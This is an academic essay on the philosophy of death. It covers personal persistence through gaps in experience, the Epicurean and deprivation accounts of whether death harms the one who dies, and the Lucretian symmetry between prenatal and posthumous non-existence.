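Suppose that Ruth does have an hour without experience in the night. According to one view, a subject exists only while it is having experiences, so Ruth would cease to exist and someone else would wake in her bed. Dainton (2015) mentions this as an unfortunate consequence in *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves*. Most philosophers look for something that lasts through the hour, usually the living body, the capacity for consciousness, or *psychological continuity*, which consists of overlapping links of memory, character and intention.

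In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne (2005) argue that continuity of experience is what makes someone the same person over time. They start from a puzzle by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first erase all your memories and replace them with another person's. Most people would still be terrified. But if he described the same operation as two people exchanging bodies, many would expect to go wherever their memories went. Dainton and Bayne argue that the puzzle arises because people fail to distinguish continuity of experience from continuity of memory and character.

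Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, tries to support a similar view without relying on reactions to strange cases. Thinking "2 + 2 = 4" takes a moment, and he holds that anyone who thinks it can be certain of having existed throughout it. If a scientist erased all their memories in that moment, or aliens destroyed everything but their cerebrum and kept it working, they would still have finished the thought. Duncan concludes that neither memory nor the whole animal is necessary for survival. One could reply that the certainty exists only at the end, so a new subject who began to exist halfway through, with a vivid impression of having started the thought, would feel just as certain.

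Even if Duncan is right about a single thought, Ruth's experience does not continue through her dreamless hour. Defenders of these accounts therefore usually say that she lasts as long as her *capacity* for consciousness does, whether or not she is using it. Dainton goes further and says that a subject is such a capacity. He distinguishes one capacity from another by the kinds of experience it can produce, what would trigger them, and what the capacity is based on, which in Ruth's case is presumably her brain. He compares the persisting potential for experience to a railway's electrified rail, which can carry a continuous voltage even if it consists of several pieces laid end to end.

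### A night, an illness and a century

All three accounts agree about an ordinary night. Ruth's body keeps breathing, her brain still stores her memories and plans, and an alarm clock would make her conscious again.

The three accounts disagree if an illness destroys all Ruth's memories, plans and character but leaves her awake and able to feel pain. On a strict psychological account, Ruth is gone. On the other two, she survives, because the same body is alive and her capacity for experience never stopped. Real amnesia is rarely so complete. People usually keep their language and many habits, so a defender of the psychological account can say that some links remain. But if doctors had warned Ruth that the woman in her bed next month would be in agony and remember nothing of her life, she would probably have dreaded it as something that would happen to her. This favours the bodily and capacity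 accounts.

A century of suspended life is a harder case for both the psychological and the bodily accounts of survival. A man who wakes in a clinic a hundred years after a company froze him might remember the drive there as if it were that morning. On the psychological account, he is the same man, provided that storing those memories in his brain was enough. If survival depends on having the same living body, we have to decide whether the animal continued to exist while its life processes were stopped or came back into existence when they restarted.

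On the capacity account, whether the frozen man survived depends on how we describe the thawing. No sound or touch could produce an experience in a frozen brain. If thawing only lets the brain use a capacity it had all along, he survived. If thawing rebuilds the capacity, someone new may have woken up with his memories. Defenders could say that a brain only needs to be able to *regain* the capacity. But if it must do so without outside help, the frozen man doesn't qualify, because he needed doctors. It is hard to believe that his survival depends on whether ice in the brain counts as an obstacle or as damage.

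### Parfit on whether identity matters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that we may not need to settle such questions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a different body, and that both resulting people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be Parfit, because they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. So it seems that he has not survived. But if only one half had been transplanted successfully, we would have said that he had, and he argues that a second success cannot make the outcome as bad as death.

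Parfit concluded that the right psychological links with someone in the future are what matters in survival, rather than identity. The links and identity normally go together, but one could exist without the other. We already know that the man in the clinic has the same body and memories and is having experiences again. There may be no further fact to discover about whether he is *really* the same person. Parfit found that this view made his own death seem less bad. Death would break the direct links between his present experiences and later ones, but other people would still remember him or be influenced by his thoughts.

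Ruth's illness is a problem for him, because it would destroy those psychological links, yet she would still have reason to dread the pain. Her capacity for experience also seems to matter. In *Persistence Without Personhood*, Gottlieb (2021) suggests a way to accept both points. He argues that continuity of experience does not guarantee that someone survives as the same *person*, though the subject may survive. Ruth may then be right to dread the pain, and her family may be right that much of what mattered about her survival has been lost.

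### A gap has two edges

In all these cases, someone eventually wakes up. James's broken edges can meet only if there is experience both before and after the gap. Death leaves only the earlier edge, the person's last experience. Some writers propose that another person's experience could supply the later one, but that needs a separate argument, since Peter never wakes up with Paul's past.

People sometimes say that death will be like an anaesthetic, but the comparison is limited. Someone who says "I closed my eyes, and the next moment I was in the recovery room" is describing how the gap seemed after waking. Death will not seem to pass in an instant, because there is no later moment at which the person could look back on it.

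An interval without experience is a gap only if experience later resumes. While the man was in the freezer, nobody could have known whether he was in a gap or had already had his last experience.

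## Whether the permanent loss of experience is bad for the person who loses it

Being dead might be bad for a person even if nobody can experience it. Epicurus denied this because he thought everything good or bad for us lies in sensation, and he concluded that people have no reason to fear death. He did not deny that dying can hurt or that families grieve.

### The argument in steps

Epicurus left parts of his argument unstated. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, supplied them in order to defend it. If we apply his version to a woman called Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25, it runs roughly as follows:

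1. Something is bad for Hilda only if she can experience it at some time.
2. She can experience something only if it begins before her death.
3. Her being dead does not begin before her death.
4. So she can never experience being dead.
5. So being dead is not bad for her.

Premise 3 is true by definition, so a critic has to reject premise 1 or premise 2.

Rosenbaum defends premise 2 by arguing that a person can experience something only if it affects her. Effects come after their causes, and nothing that begins after Hilda's death can affect her, because she no longer exists. A later event could affect her corpse, but he denies that she is her corpse. He uses "experience" broadly, since he thinks that someone who absorbs a little radiation without noticing has, in one sense, undergone an experience.

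The philosopher Harry Silverstein objected that future events are as real as events in distant places, so Hilda could grieve over her own death as she might over a friend's death abroad. Rosenbaum answers that people in Britain in the early 1940s dreaded a Nazi invasion that never happened. They had strong feelings about it, but nobody experienced it.

His argument for premise 1 is less convincing. He imagines an orchestra playing Mozart horribly and a man who has always been deaf. The performance is not bad for the man, because he cannot hear it. But the only thing wrong with the performance is how it sounds. If the orchestra had played beautifully, the man would have missed that too, and many people would say this makes his deafness bad for him. Death seems more like this kind of loss than like hearing a bad performance.

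### Betrayals and a missed wedding

Premise 1 is more cautious than the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. The saying implies that something is bad for a person only if they actually experience it, while Rosenbaum requires only that they could experience it.

Nagel challenged the saying "what you don't know can't hurt you" with the example of a man whose friends ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it, but most people would still call this a misfortune for him. Nagel argued that finding out would make the man unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. If the betrayal were bad only because finding out would upset him, it would be unclear why he should be upset.

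Rosenbaum can accept all this, since the man could have found out. Cyr's *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* explains that John Martin Fischer therefore changed the example so that the false friends arrange for someone called White to watch over the victim and stop anyone who tries to tell him. The victim can no longer discover the betrayal, but it seems just as bad for him as before. An Epicurean can reply that the victim, unlike Hilda, is at least alive and able to have experiences. But this reply no longer requires that the victim be able to experience the harm, only that he be alive.

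The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that losing consciousness can be bad for someone who would otherwise have enjoyed a happy occasion. Suppose doctors sedate a woman on the morning of her daughter's wedding and she sleeps through it. She wakes up but dies of a heart attack before anyone tells her what she missed. She never felt bad about it, so the saying implies that it did her no harm. Premise 1 allows that it did, because she could have learned about it. But missing the wedding was bad for her because she would have enjoyed it, whether or not she could learn that she had missed it. If she had died that morning, she would have missed the same wedding. It is hard to see why missing it would be bad for her if she was asleep but not if she was dead.

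The same reasoning explains why an anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient. It gives him no pleasure, but it prevents pain. Epicurus seems to have assumed that something can be bad for us only by being unpleasant or causing something unpleasant. He overlooked that it could also be bad by preventing something pleasant. Broome (2012) argues in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life* that Epicurus's own theory of value therefore implies that death usually harms us, because it shortens a life that would have contained more good sensations.

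### Comparing two lives

On the *deprivation account*, death is bad for a person to the extent that it takes away good life the person would otherwise have had. Bradley (2007), in *How Bad Is Death?*, says this might be considered the "received view". To find out how bad a death is, we take the total well-being in the person's actual life and subtract the total the person would have had without dying then.

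Hilda is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, and we can put numbers on it. Suppose that if she had not died at 25, she would have had 25 good years, worth 8 units of well-being each, and then five years of illness, worth −4 units each. The units are artificial, but they make the comparison easier to follow. Her death took away

(25 × 8) + (5 × −4) = 200 − 20 = 180 units.

If the 25 years she lived were worth *W*, the longer life would have been worth *W* + 180. The value of her death for her is the difference, −180. She avoided five bad years but lost 25 good ones. Dying at 50 would have been best for her, since she would have had the good years without the illness.

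If the signs were reversed, she would have had 25 years of misery at −8 a year and then five better years at +4. Together those years would have been worth −180 units, so her death would have been good for her by 180 units, even though she missed the five better years.

*W* cancels out of the calculation, so how happy Hilda was before 25 makes no difference to how bad her death was. Bradley notes that people often think a death is less bad if the person has lived well or achieved great things. They may be judging the whole life, which is better if its first part was happy, but it doesn't follow that losing the rest is less bad.

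### Who suffers the loss

Even if Hilda's death made her life worth less, an Epicurean can ask who suffered the loss, since she had not yet lost anything while she was alive and now she does not exist. Schumacher (2012), in *Discussion of Experientialism and the Need for a Subject*, separates this objection from the one about experience. Someone could accept that unfelt harms are possible and still insist that a harm needs an existing person to suffer it. Schumacher quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, who wrote that "he who is not cannot be miserable". That is true, but defenders of the deprivation account do not claim that Hilda is miserable.

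Their usual answer is that the loss belongs to Hilda, who was alive until she was 25. Nagel compares death with a brain injury that leaves an intelligent man with the mind of a contented baby. He is happy as long as he is fed and dry, but we still think something terrible has happened, and we pity the intelligent adult he used to be. By contrast, Beethoven's childlessness was not a misfortune for the children he might have had, because they never existed. Hilda did exist, so we can say whose loss it was.

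Martha Nussbaum objected that the example gets some of its force from the fact that the injured man still exists. Cyr reports that she later made some concessions. Virgil is said to have asked for his *Aeneid* to be burned when he died. She thought that burning it would have changed the significance of his life's work, even though he would no longer have existed. A convinced Epicurean will answer that this would have made no difference to Virgil. But Hilda's case does not depend on whether events after a death can harm the dead, because we need only compare two possible lives, and she exists in both.

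Rosenbaum raises a related doubt about calling death a loss. A woman who loses her business to creditors is still around to notice that it is gone, but Hilda is not around to be without her life. Broome agrees that death is not a loss of this kind. His example is that Admiral Nelson lost his right arm at Santa Cruz de Tenerife, because he lived on without it, but did not lose his left arm when he died at Trafalgar, because afterwards there was no Nelson. We can also, however, compare what someone has over a whole life with what they would have had otherwise. In that sense, Hilda lost the rest of her life by dying, though not the 25 years she had already lived.

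An Epicurean can still fall back on the argument in *Death as a fact of life* (Sušnik, 2020) that something can be bad for a person's *life* without being bad for the *person*. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever. If they also made him love rolling stones, he would be doing well, but his life would still be a poor one. Similarly, dying at 25 made Hilda's life worse, but being dead does not make her worse off, because it changes nothing in her body or mind while she exists.

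This preserves Epicurus's conclusion but makes it much less comforting. Sušnik himself thinks people care about how their lives turn out, sometimes more than about their own well-being. He expects most of us would rather be an architect who becomes famous after death than one whose celebrated bridge collapses a week after the funeral. If he is right, telling Hilda that her early death will be bad only for her life is unlikely to reassure her.

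### When the harm happens

If death harms Hilda, it seems she should suffer the harm at some time, which may differ from the time it is caused. In Broome's example, someone drops a banana skin in the road and you slip on it later. Dropping the skin causes the harm, but you don't suffer it until you fall. Hilda's death causes the harm when she dies, but that leaves open when, if ever, she suffers it.

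Julian Lamont argues that a person is harmed by death at the moment she dies, because that is when it becomes settled that she will miss the good years she would have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that catching flu may settle that you will be ill next week, but you are not worse off until you are ill.

George Pitcher's work suggests that death can harm people *before* they die. Suppose Hilda, at 24, badly wants to finish a novel but will die first. Her effort is already going to fail, although she does not know it, and her death does not have to change the past to make this true. But Pitcher's answer covers only desires that she already has. If she would have loved being a grandmother but has never thought about it, her death takes this away without defeating any desire.

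Neil Feit and Ben Bradley place the harm after death. On their view, Hilda is worse off in each of the 25 years when she would have had 8 units but has none. She is better off dead in the next five years, when she would have been ill. This fits the missed wedding well, because the sedated woman is worse off while the others are dancing.

It is hard to justify giving a dead person a well-being of zero. A living person in dreamless sleep may have a well-being of zero, because she is the kind of thing that can do well or badly. A bag of concrete has no level of well-being at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same is true of the dead. Feit and Bradley could reply that past people are as real as present ones, so we can still say true things about them. It is true that Socrates is not happy today, but it does not follow that he has a well-being of zero. According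 to a review of Bradley's *Well-being and Death* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, most theorists deny that anyone can be worse off after death.

Others think the harm has no definite time. Nagel observes that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though the two men were never alive at the same time, and asks when this was true. William Grey takes Nagel to mean that the timing of the harm is vague, like the onset of baldness. But even a vague period has to come before, during or after the death, so this does not avoid the earlier problems.

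Broome argues that death harms us, although there is no time at which it does so. If an editor cuts the last chapter of a book, the book becomes six thousand words shorter, but the remaining pages are unchanged. We find the loss by comparing the shortened book as a whole with the original. Likewise, Hilda's life contains 180 fewer units than it would have, although no year she lived through was any worse. Similarly, Fred Feldman holds that it is always true that her death is bad for her, much as it is always true that six is less than seven.

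This seems the best answer, because it requires only the same comparison between two lives that made death look bad. It means giving up the idea that every harm happens at some time. That idea fits broken legs and toothache, but we have no strong reason to think it must apply to the total value of a life.

Broome also suggests a different reading of Epicurus, on which death may harm us but we should not mind it, because each of us should care only about what is happening to us now. If Hilda followed this advice, she would never care about her death, but she would also have no reason of her own to see a dentist before her tooth started to hurt.

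### Lacks that harm nobody

If missing out on good things is enough for harm, the deprivation account may imply that far too many things harm us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who is not a genius. Being one might have made her life much better, but few people would say that not being one harmed her. Or suppose a stranger decides to give her a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. Her life is worse than it would have been if he had lived, but it sounds odd to say that his death harmed her. An Epicurean can argue that dying at 25 likewise makes a person's life less good than it would have been without harming that person.

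One response is to ignore goods that a person was very unlikely to get. Nagel considers a more specific limit, that something normal for the species does not count as a misfortune. On this view, dying in old age may be no more a misfortune for a human being than blindness is for a mole. This would explain why people find it tragic that Keats died in his twenties but not that Tolstoy died at 82. But Nagel is not satisfied with this limit, because if all human beings inevitably died after six months of agony, the agony would be just as bad.

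Timmerman (2021), in *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You*, distinguishes how bad a death is from how much reason there is to lament it. In one example, Betty has a heart defect and will die within a month. To make Betty's death as bad for her as possible, a billionaire who hates her signs a binding agreement to give her all of the billionaire's money if she recovers. On the deprivation account, the agreement makes Betty's death much worse for her. But she has no more reason to lament it than before, because she never had a realistic chance of living to collect the money. Timmerman proposes that how much we should lament a death depends partly on how much good life the person could reasonably have expected.

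Hilda's death differs from her not being a genius because, at 25 and in good health, she could reasonably expect decades more life, but she had no reason to expect genius. She was also already enjoying the life that death cut short. If she had been a genius and an injury had taken that away, few people would call the injury harmless.

### What permanence adds

If Hilda spends an hour of one of her good years under anaesthetic, she loses less than a thousandth of a unit. If she falls into a coma at 25, ages normally and wakes at 35, she loses ten good years, or 80 units. If she never wakes, she loses all 180.

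Suppose a company freezes a woman at 25, when she has thirty years left to live, and thaws her ten years later without her having aged. She may lose nothing, because she still has all thirty years ahead of her. Nagel thinks this is why long suspended animation appeals to people, although their friends may have died and the language may have changed by the time they wake. How long she is unconscious therefore matters much less than how much waking life she has left afterward.

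The deprivation account also implies that the loss is finite, even though death is permanent. If Hilda would otherwise have died at 55, she loses nothing more after that age. Nagel points out that Shakespeare has not suffered more of the evil of death than Proust, although Shakespeare has been dead for three centuries longer. Nagel also thinks that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now and dying twenty years later without waking. On this account, permanence is bad only because the person never gets any of the good life she is missing. But in a footnote, Nagel suspects that the account leaves out something about the prospect of "permanent nothingness".

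The South African philosopher David Benatar said in an interview with Ohlin (2017), his publisher's philosophy editor, that death is part of our misfortune because it annihilates us, even when it is the lesser of two evils. Timmerman explains that Benatar thinks we have an interest in continuing to exist as well as in the good things we would get from more life. On his view, death defeats our interest in existing even when it takes away none of those good things.

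Benatar believes that human lives are generally bad and that it is better never to come into existence. Klampfer (2024), in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*, notes that it seems to follow that we should welcome a quick and painless death, but Benatar rejects this conclusion. He can do so consistently if annihilation is a serious harm in itself, since dying may then be worse than going on with a poor life.

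Benatar also appeals to cases that seem to count against the deprivation account. Suppose two assassins shoot a man called Trevor at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot seems to have deprived him of anything, because he would have died from the other. Timmerman answers that the two shots *together* deprived him of a long life. Benatar also thinks that someone facing unbearable suffering from an illness can welcome death and still deeply regret that annihilation is the only way out. Timmerman agrees about the regret, but thinks such a person can regret not having the long and healthy life that would have been possible without the illness.

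In a third case, from Frances Kamm, "Limbo Man" would like to go into a coma and have his remaining good years later, even though he would gain no extra ones. He seems to want only to put off the end. Timmerman suspects that people who share this preference are imagining other benefits, such as living to see a child graduate. If we hold everything else equal, it is much less clear that waiting is better for him.

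Timmerman also argues directly against Benatar with the case of Diego, who is dying of cancer and has only pain ahead of him. Diego can die painlessly now, or he can suffer for a time and then lie in a coma forever without any experience. We can suppose that the suffering is slightly less bad than annihilation, however bad annihilation is. Benatar's view then implies that Diego should choose to suffer, although he gains only an endless coma. Most people would surely tell him to choose the painless death.

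Benatar could reply that avoiding annihilation matters only as a tie-breaker between otherwise equally good options. That would fit Limbo Man, and Diego could avoid the pain. But annihilation would then be less bad than a pinprick, and Benatar needs it to be a serious harm.

He might say instead that an endless coma *is* annihilation, since he defines annihilation as the irreversible end of consciousness. But Timmerman supposes that Diego's coma is reversible, so Diego's loss of experience is permanent without being irreversible, like that of a frozen man whom nobody ever thaws. If annihilation is what harms us, Diego escapes a great harm as long as doctors could wake him, even though they never do. It is hard to believe that it would be worth Diego's while to endure any pain just to keep a possibility that is never used.

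In another version of the case, Diego stays awake forever, with experiences that are neither good nor bad. Some people might accept a little pain for that. Nagel could explain why, because he thinks experience is valuable in itself, whether or not it is pleasant. But then Diego would be enduring the pain to keep something good, and the deprivation account already counts the loss of experience as part of what makes death bad.

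## Non-existence before birth and after death

Suppose Hilda was born in 1990 and died in 2015, at 25. She would have had more years if she had died later, but also if she had been born earlier. If she had been born in 1960 and still died in 2015, she would have reached 55. Her family mourn the years she lost after 2015, but nobody mourns the thirty years before 1990. This is a difficulty for the deprivation account, because her late birth and her early death both left her with less good life than she might have had.

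Lucretius compared the two periods about two thousand years ago. Philosophers now call them *prenatal non-existence*, the time before a person began to exist, and *posthumous non-existence*, the time after the person has ceased to exist. (Someone who thinks that people go on existing for a while as corpses can compare the two periods without experience instead.)

### What Lucretius wrote

Lucretius set out Epicurus's philosophy in a long Latin poem, *On the Nature of Things*, and in its third book he twice compares the time before birth with the time after death. In one passage he recalls the wars between Rome and Carthage, which ended before he was born. They shook the whole world, he writes, but "in the time that went before we felt no pain" (translated in *Lucretius, Symmetry Arguments, and Fearing Death*, Warren 2001). He says that, in the same way, nothing will be able to stir our senses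 after we die, even if earth, sea and sky are mixed together. In the other passage he asks us to look back at the endless time before our birth, which was nothing to us. Nature, he writes, "offers this reflection to us of the future time after our eventual death".

Warren points out that such a comparison can support two conclusions. The weaker is that being dead will not matter to us once we are dead, just as not yet existing did not matter to us before we existed. The stronger is that the prospect of being dead should not trouble us now, since our past non-existence does not trouble us now. A person can accept the weaker conclusion and still be upset today that her life will end.

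Lucretius draws only the weaker conclusion in the Carthage passage. He writes about what we felt then and what we will feel after death, but not what we feel now. The mirror passage is harder to interpret, because anyone who looks into a mirror is looking in the present. Warren again relies on the tense of the verb, noting that Lucretius wrote that the past *was* nothing to us when he could easily have written *is*.

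Mitsis, in *Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life*, relies on the context to interpret the mirror passage instead. By that point, Lucretius has turned to the complaint that death cuts short the pleasures of the living, such as those of a parent with small children. Mitsis therefore takes the passage to be about our present attitudes. If we valued a long life for its own sake, we would mind that ours began so late, but we don't. On this reading, the passage supports Epicurus's strange claim that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time.

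If Warren is right, the Epicureans still had another answer for the woman who is upset this evening. Epicurus told Menoeceus that it is foolish to fear in advance something that will not hurt when it comes. That is a good answer to someone who expects being dead to be painful, but a poor one to someone who minds losing the rest of her life, since she never supposed that the loss would hurt.

### The modern argument

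Modern philosophers mostly discuss the stronger version, whether or not Lucretius intended it. The *symmetry argument*, as they call it, runs roughly as follows:

1. It is reasonable not to be distressed now by our prenatal non-existence.
2. Prenatal and posthumous non-existence do not differ in any way that matters.
3. If two things do not differ in any way that matters, it is irrational to be distressed by one and not by the other.
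4. So it is irrational to be distressed now by our posthumous non-existence.

In *Prenatal and Posthumous Nonexistence*, Cyr states the argument in terms of badness instead of distress. In this version, prenatal non-existence is not bad for us, death is not relevantly different, and so death is not bad for us either. Something can be bad for people without giving them much reason to be upset about it, so the argument about badness could fail even if the one about distress succeeds. Most replies are meant to work against both.

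People do regard non-existence before birth and after death differently. The philosopher Jens Johansson gives the example of the singer Amy Winehouse, who died at 27. A funeral for her was appropriate, but a ceremony lamenting that she had not been born earlier would be ridiculous.

Premises 2 and 3 require only that we treat the two periods alike. We could do that by starting to regret our late births. Fred Feldman makes a similar suggestion, that we try to see late birth as bad instead of ceasing to see early death as bad. Cyr finds this even harder to believe than the Epicurean conclusion. It is easier to accept that late birth is bad than that we should be distressed by it. Hilda could agree that thirty more years at the start would have made her life better, and still not be distressed about missing them.

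Most critics reject premise 2 and look for a difference that matters between non-existence before birth and after death. That difference must *justify* our attitudes, not just explain them. For example, people care more about their future than their past. But as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Death Bad?* (2020) notes, Lucretius can agree that we have this bias and answer that the bias is the problem. Critics then need a separate argument that the bias is reasonable.

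### Whether anyone could have been born earlier

According to Nagel, death deprives a person of something, but being born late does not. If Hilda had not died in 2015, she would have been alive in 2016. But she could not have been born early enough to be alive in 1961, because "anyone born substantially earlier than he was would have been someone else" (Nagel, quoted in Cyr). Nagel made an exception for the few weeks by which a birth can be premature.

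Nagel pictured one person's possible lives as branches from a single beginning. Hilda, born in 1990, might have studied law or medicine and might have died at 25 or at 90, but all of these lives start with the same baby. Lives that start with different babies belong to different people, even if they end the same way.

Many philosophers would support this by arguing that a person has to come from a particular egg and sperm. If Hilda's parents had had a daughter ten years earlier, she would have come from different cells and would have been Hilda's older sister. But this argument makes the cells essential to Hilda, not the date. 1000-Word Philosophy points out that in vitro fertilisation separates the two. If a clinic freezes an embryo in 2000 and implants it in 2010, it could have implanted it in 2001 instead, and apparently the same person would have been born nine years earlier. Cyr rejects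 Nagel's reply because of a case like this. A defender could say that the person already existed in the freezer, so earlier implantation would not have made her exist any sooner. But her experiences would have begun nine years sooner, so she still missed nine years in which she could have had experiences.

Robert Nozick imagined a case in which everyone could have been born much earlier. People grow from spores that have existed for an indefinitely long time, and a spore naturally hatches no more than a hundred years before it ceases to exist. Then someone finds a way to hatch spores early, and people who hatch this way have thousands of years of active life ahead. Anyone who had hatched at the usual time could think of the thousands of years they might have had. Nagel agreed that they would have something to regret, but he thought the regret would feel different from what many people feel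 about death.

For this reason he was not satisfied with his own reply, and in a footnote he called it too sophisticated to explain such a simple difference in attitude. People who had never heard of eggs and sperm did not grieve over the centuries before their birth either. If nobody could have been born earlier, that might justify the difference, but it would not explain why people feel it.

Even the justification is doubtful, because people can regret what could not have been otherwise. Mitsis quotes Derek Parfit's example of the Pythagoreans, who regretted learning that the square root of two is not a rational number. Mitsis answers that nobody doubts such regrets are possible, and that the question is whether they are rational. That is fair, but anyone who thinks it is always irrational to regret a necessary truth still has to explain why.

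Mitsis has a better objection to Nagel. Suppose a man who believes he is thirty learns that his adoption agency's records were wrong and he is twenty-nine. He is the same man, so there is no puzzle about identity, but he has had one year less of life than he thought. He would probably mind this much less than learning that he was going to die a year early, or even a few weeks early. Being further from old age might console him, but he would probably still not be very upset if he were going to die on the same date either way. The difference in attitude therefore remains in a case where Nagel's point does not apply.

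### Thin and thick selves

The philosopher Frederik Kaufman developed Nagel's idea in a way that avoids the problem of the frozen embryo. According to Cyr, he distinguishes two senses of "person". The *thin* self is whatever makes someone that individual, perhaps a body, a brain or a soul. The *thick* self also includes the memories, values and attachments of a particular life. Kaufman can grant that Hilda's thin self might have begun in 1960. But that girl would have grown up with other friends and ideas, and she would have been a stranger to the Hilda we know. Kaufman thinks we fear death because we would lose the life we know from the inside. On his view, an earlier birth would have given the extra years to a different thick self, so only death deprives the self we care about of anything.

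John Martin Fischer and Daniel Speak replied that people often wish for a radically different life. A man who grew up in poverty may wish that he had been born to rich parents, although he would have had other memories and probably other values. If his wish makes sense, he can prefer a thick self that he doesn't have, so he could also prefer one that began earlier. Kaufman answered that preferring something does not prove that it was possible.

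Glen Pettigrove's example is also evidence against Kaufman's view. Suppose a woman learns in middle age that she was nearly kidnapped and sold as a baby. She would think that she had nearly had a very different life, not that she had nearly failed to exist. She seems to identify with the baby, who would have become somebody else in Kaufman's thick sense if the kidnapping had happened. She may still be very glad that she got the life she did. If Kaufman claimed only that this gladness is reasonable, he could justify some of the difference in attitude. But he makes the stronger claim that an earlier birth would not have benefited her at all. That is true only if she doesn't care about her thin self, and she seems to care about it.

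Fischer and Speak leave it unclear who compares the two lives. A thin self that is only a bare essence has no opinions, and a thick self would have to imagine being something it could not have been. One solution is to treat the thin self as a present point of consciousness, the "I" that is aware at this moment. Suppose a nurse in Leeds wonders whether she would have been happier as a medieval nun. On this view, she is asking now which of two people it would be better to be, not whether the same point of consciousness could have existed in 1300. That point is present by definition and has no starting date that anyone could move.

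This idea makes sense of her question, but a bare point of consciousness seems to have no preferences by which to judge lives. If she decides that the convent would have been too quiet, she is presumably relying on the tastes she has as a nurse from Leeds. The idea also doesn't show whether anyone could actually have been born earlier. At best it removes Kaufman's objection to the symmetry argument, without justifying or explaining our different attitudes to the two periods.

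Meier (2018), in *What matters in the mirror of time*, applies Parfit's distinction between identity and what matters in survival to different possible lives. He accepts that the same individual could have lived longer by being born earlier or dying later, but holds that only psychological continuity gives us a reason to care, and that the two cases differ in this respect.

If Hilda reaches 55 by dying later, her life still includes all of her first 25 years. At 40, she remembers the actual Hilda's school and may have finished her novel. A life that begins in 1960 contains none of this, so no chain of memory or intention links the actual Hilda to the extra years. This reply improves on Kaufman's because it doesn't require that an earlier birth be impossible or that the person born earlier be someone else.

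If psychological continuity is what we should care about, Meier's reply justifies the difference. But if Ruth could reasonably dread pain that would come after she lost her memories, continuity cannot be the only basis for caring about oneself.

Meier adds that Lucretius anticipated Parfit's distinction but missed what it meant for his own argument. Lucretius considered the possibility of our atoms one day coming together again exactly as they are now. Mitsis explains that Lucretius thought this should not concern us, because no unbroken chain of memory would connect us to the new person. We are equally unconcerned about any earlier people our atoms may have formed. Someone who reasons like this has a motive for caring about next year that he lacks for the years before his birth, since memory connects him to next year.

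### Non-existence that ends and non-existence that does not

Another reply is that our non-existence before birth ended, while our non-existence after death never will. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, reports a version of this from Frances Kamm. Hilda's non-existence before 1990 did not prevent her life from continuing once it began, but being dead does.

This difference is smaller than it seems. No part of Hilda's life comes after her posthumous non-existence or before her prenatal non-existence. If time had no beginning, she had never existed before 1990, just as she will never exist after 2015. Lucretius could say that this is what he meant by a mirror. If it is bad that no life follows the later period, we need to know why it isn't bad that none came before the earlier one.

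The length of time cannot be the reason, because Hilda lost only the thirty years she would otherwise have lived, however long she stays dead. Permanence matters more when we consider what could follow death. If someone brought Hilda back after ten thousand years and she then lived the thirty years she had missed, she would have lost much less by dying early. But if she learned at 24 that she had already lived thirty happy years ten thousand years ago and had forgotten them, she would probably not feel much better about dying at 25. So we care about the permanence of death because we want more life *ahead* of us, which is the preference the reply was supposed to justify.

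Limbo Man wants to postpone his end by spending part of his life in a coma. Leak mentions Kamm's further point that Limbo Man would not want to have existed earlier in a coma, although that would also lengthen his existence without adding experience. People who share his preference object to it all being over and don't care how long they exist in total. This helps explain why they fear death and not late birth, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

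Death interrupts a person's plans and relationships, which being born late does not do, and this related difference does more to justify our attitudes. When Hilda died, she left a novel half written and friends she had expected to see that weekend. She left nothing unfinished by not having been born in 1960, because she had not started anything. This gives people with plans and attachments a reason to mind death more than they mind having been born late. It gives less of a reason to someone who has finished what she wanted to do, though she may still want to live.

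### Hopes and wishes

Rabenberg (2021), in *Lucretian Puzzles*, argues that people have been asking three different questions about these attitudes, and that the questions do not all have the same answer. In his view, the best answer would give a good reason for the difference, and one that people actually have, so it would both justify and explain our attitudes.

Rabenberg's *hope puzzle* is that many of us would like to have a thousand good years ahead, however unrealistic that is, but hardly anyone hopes to have already been alive for a thousand years. He answers that we have good reason to hope that we are not seriously mistaken about our own lives. He was thirty when he finished the paper. If he had in fact existed for fifty years, he would have had to wonder whether his parents were really his parents and what he had been doing for the other twenty years. Living for another thousand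 years would require major medical advances, but it would not mean that he had been wrong about who he was.

This is a good reason not to hope for a much longer past, but it works less well for small additions. Mitsis also considers what happens if the adopted man turns out to be a year *older* than he thought. If his date of death stays the same, he has had an extra year of life and was wrong only about his date of birth. He would probably still be much less pleased than if he had gained a year at the end.

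The *wish puzzle* is about how our lives might have gone. A woman whose doctor gives her a week to live can no longer hope for ten more years, but she can wish for them. She is unlikely to wish that she had been born ten years earlier. Nagel's reply applies to this puzzle because it is about which lives were possible. It cannot solve the hope puzzle, because even if nobody could have been born earlier than they were, we could not infer from this when they were actually born.

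Elizabeth Harman offered two solutions to the wish puzzle, and Rabenberg discusses both. The first is that we are attached to our actual lives. If the dying woman had been born ten years earlier, she would probably never have met her husband or had her children, but she would still have them if she died ten years later. Rabenberg thinks this may justify some people in wishing for a later death but not an earlier birth. But a man who loved only his parents and had no projects he cared about could also reasonably wish to die later, and an earlier birth might not have deprived him of anything he was attached to.

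Rabenberg also doubts that every attachment gives us a reason of this kind. Someone who has driven the same car for five years may sensibly refuse to swap it for a better one. But it is harder to see why she should be glad she did not buy the better car in the first place, since if she had, she would never have become attached to the old one.

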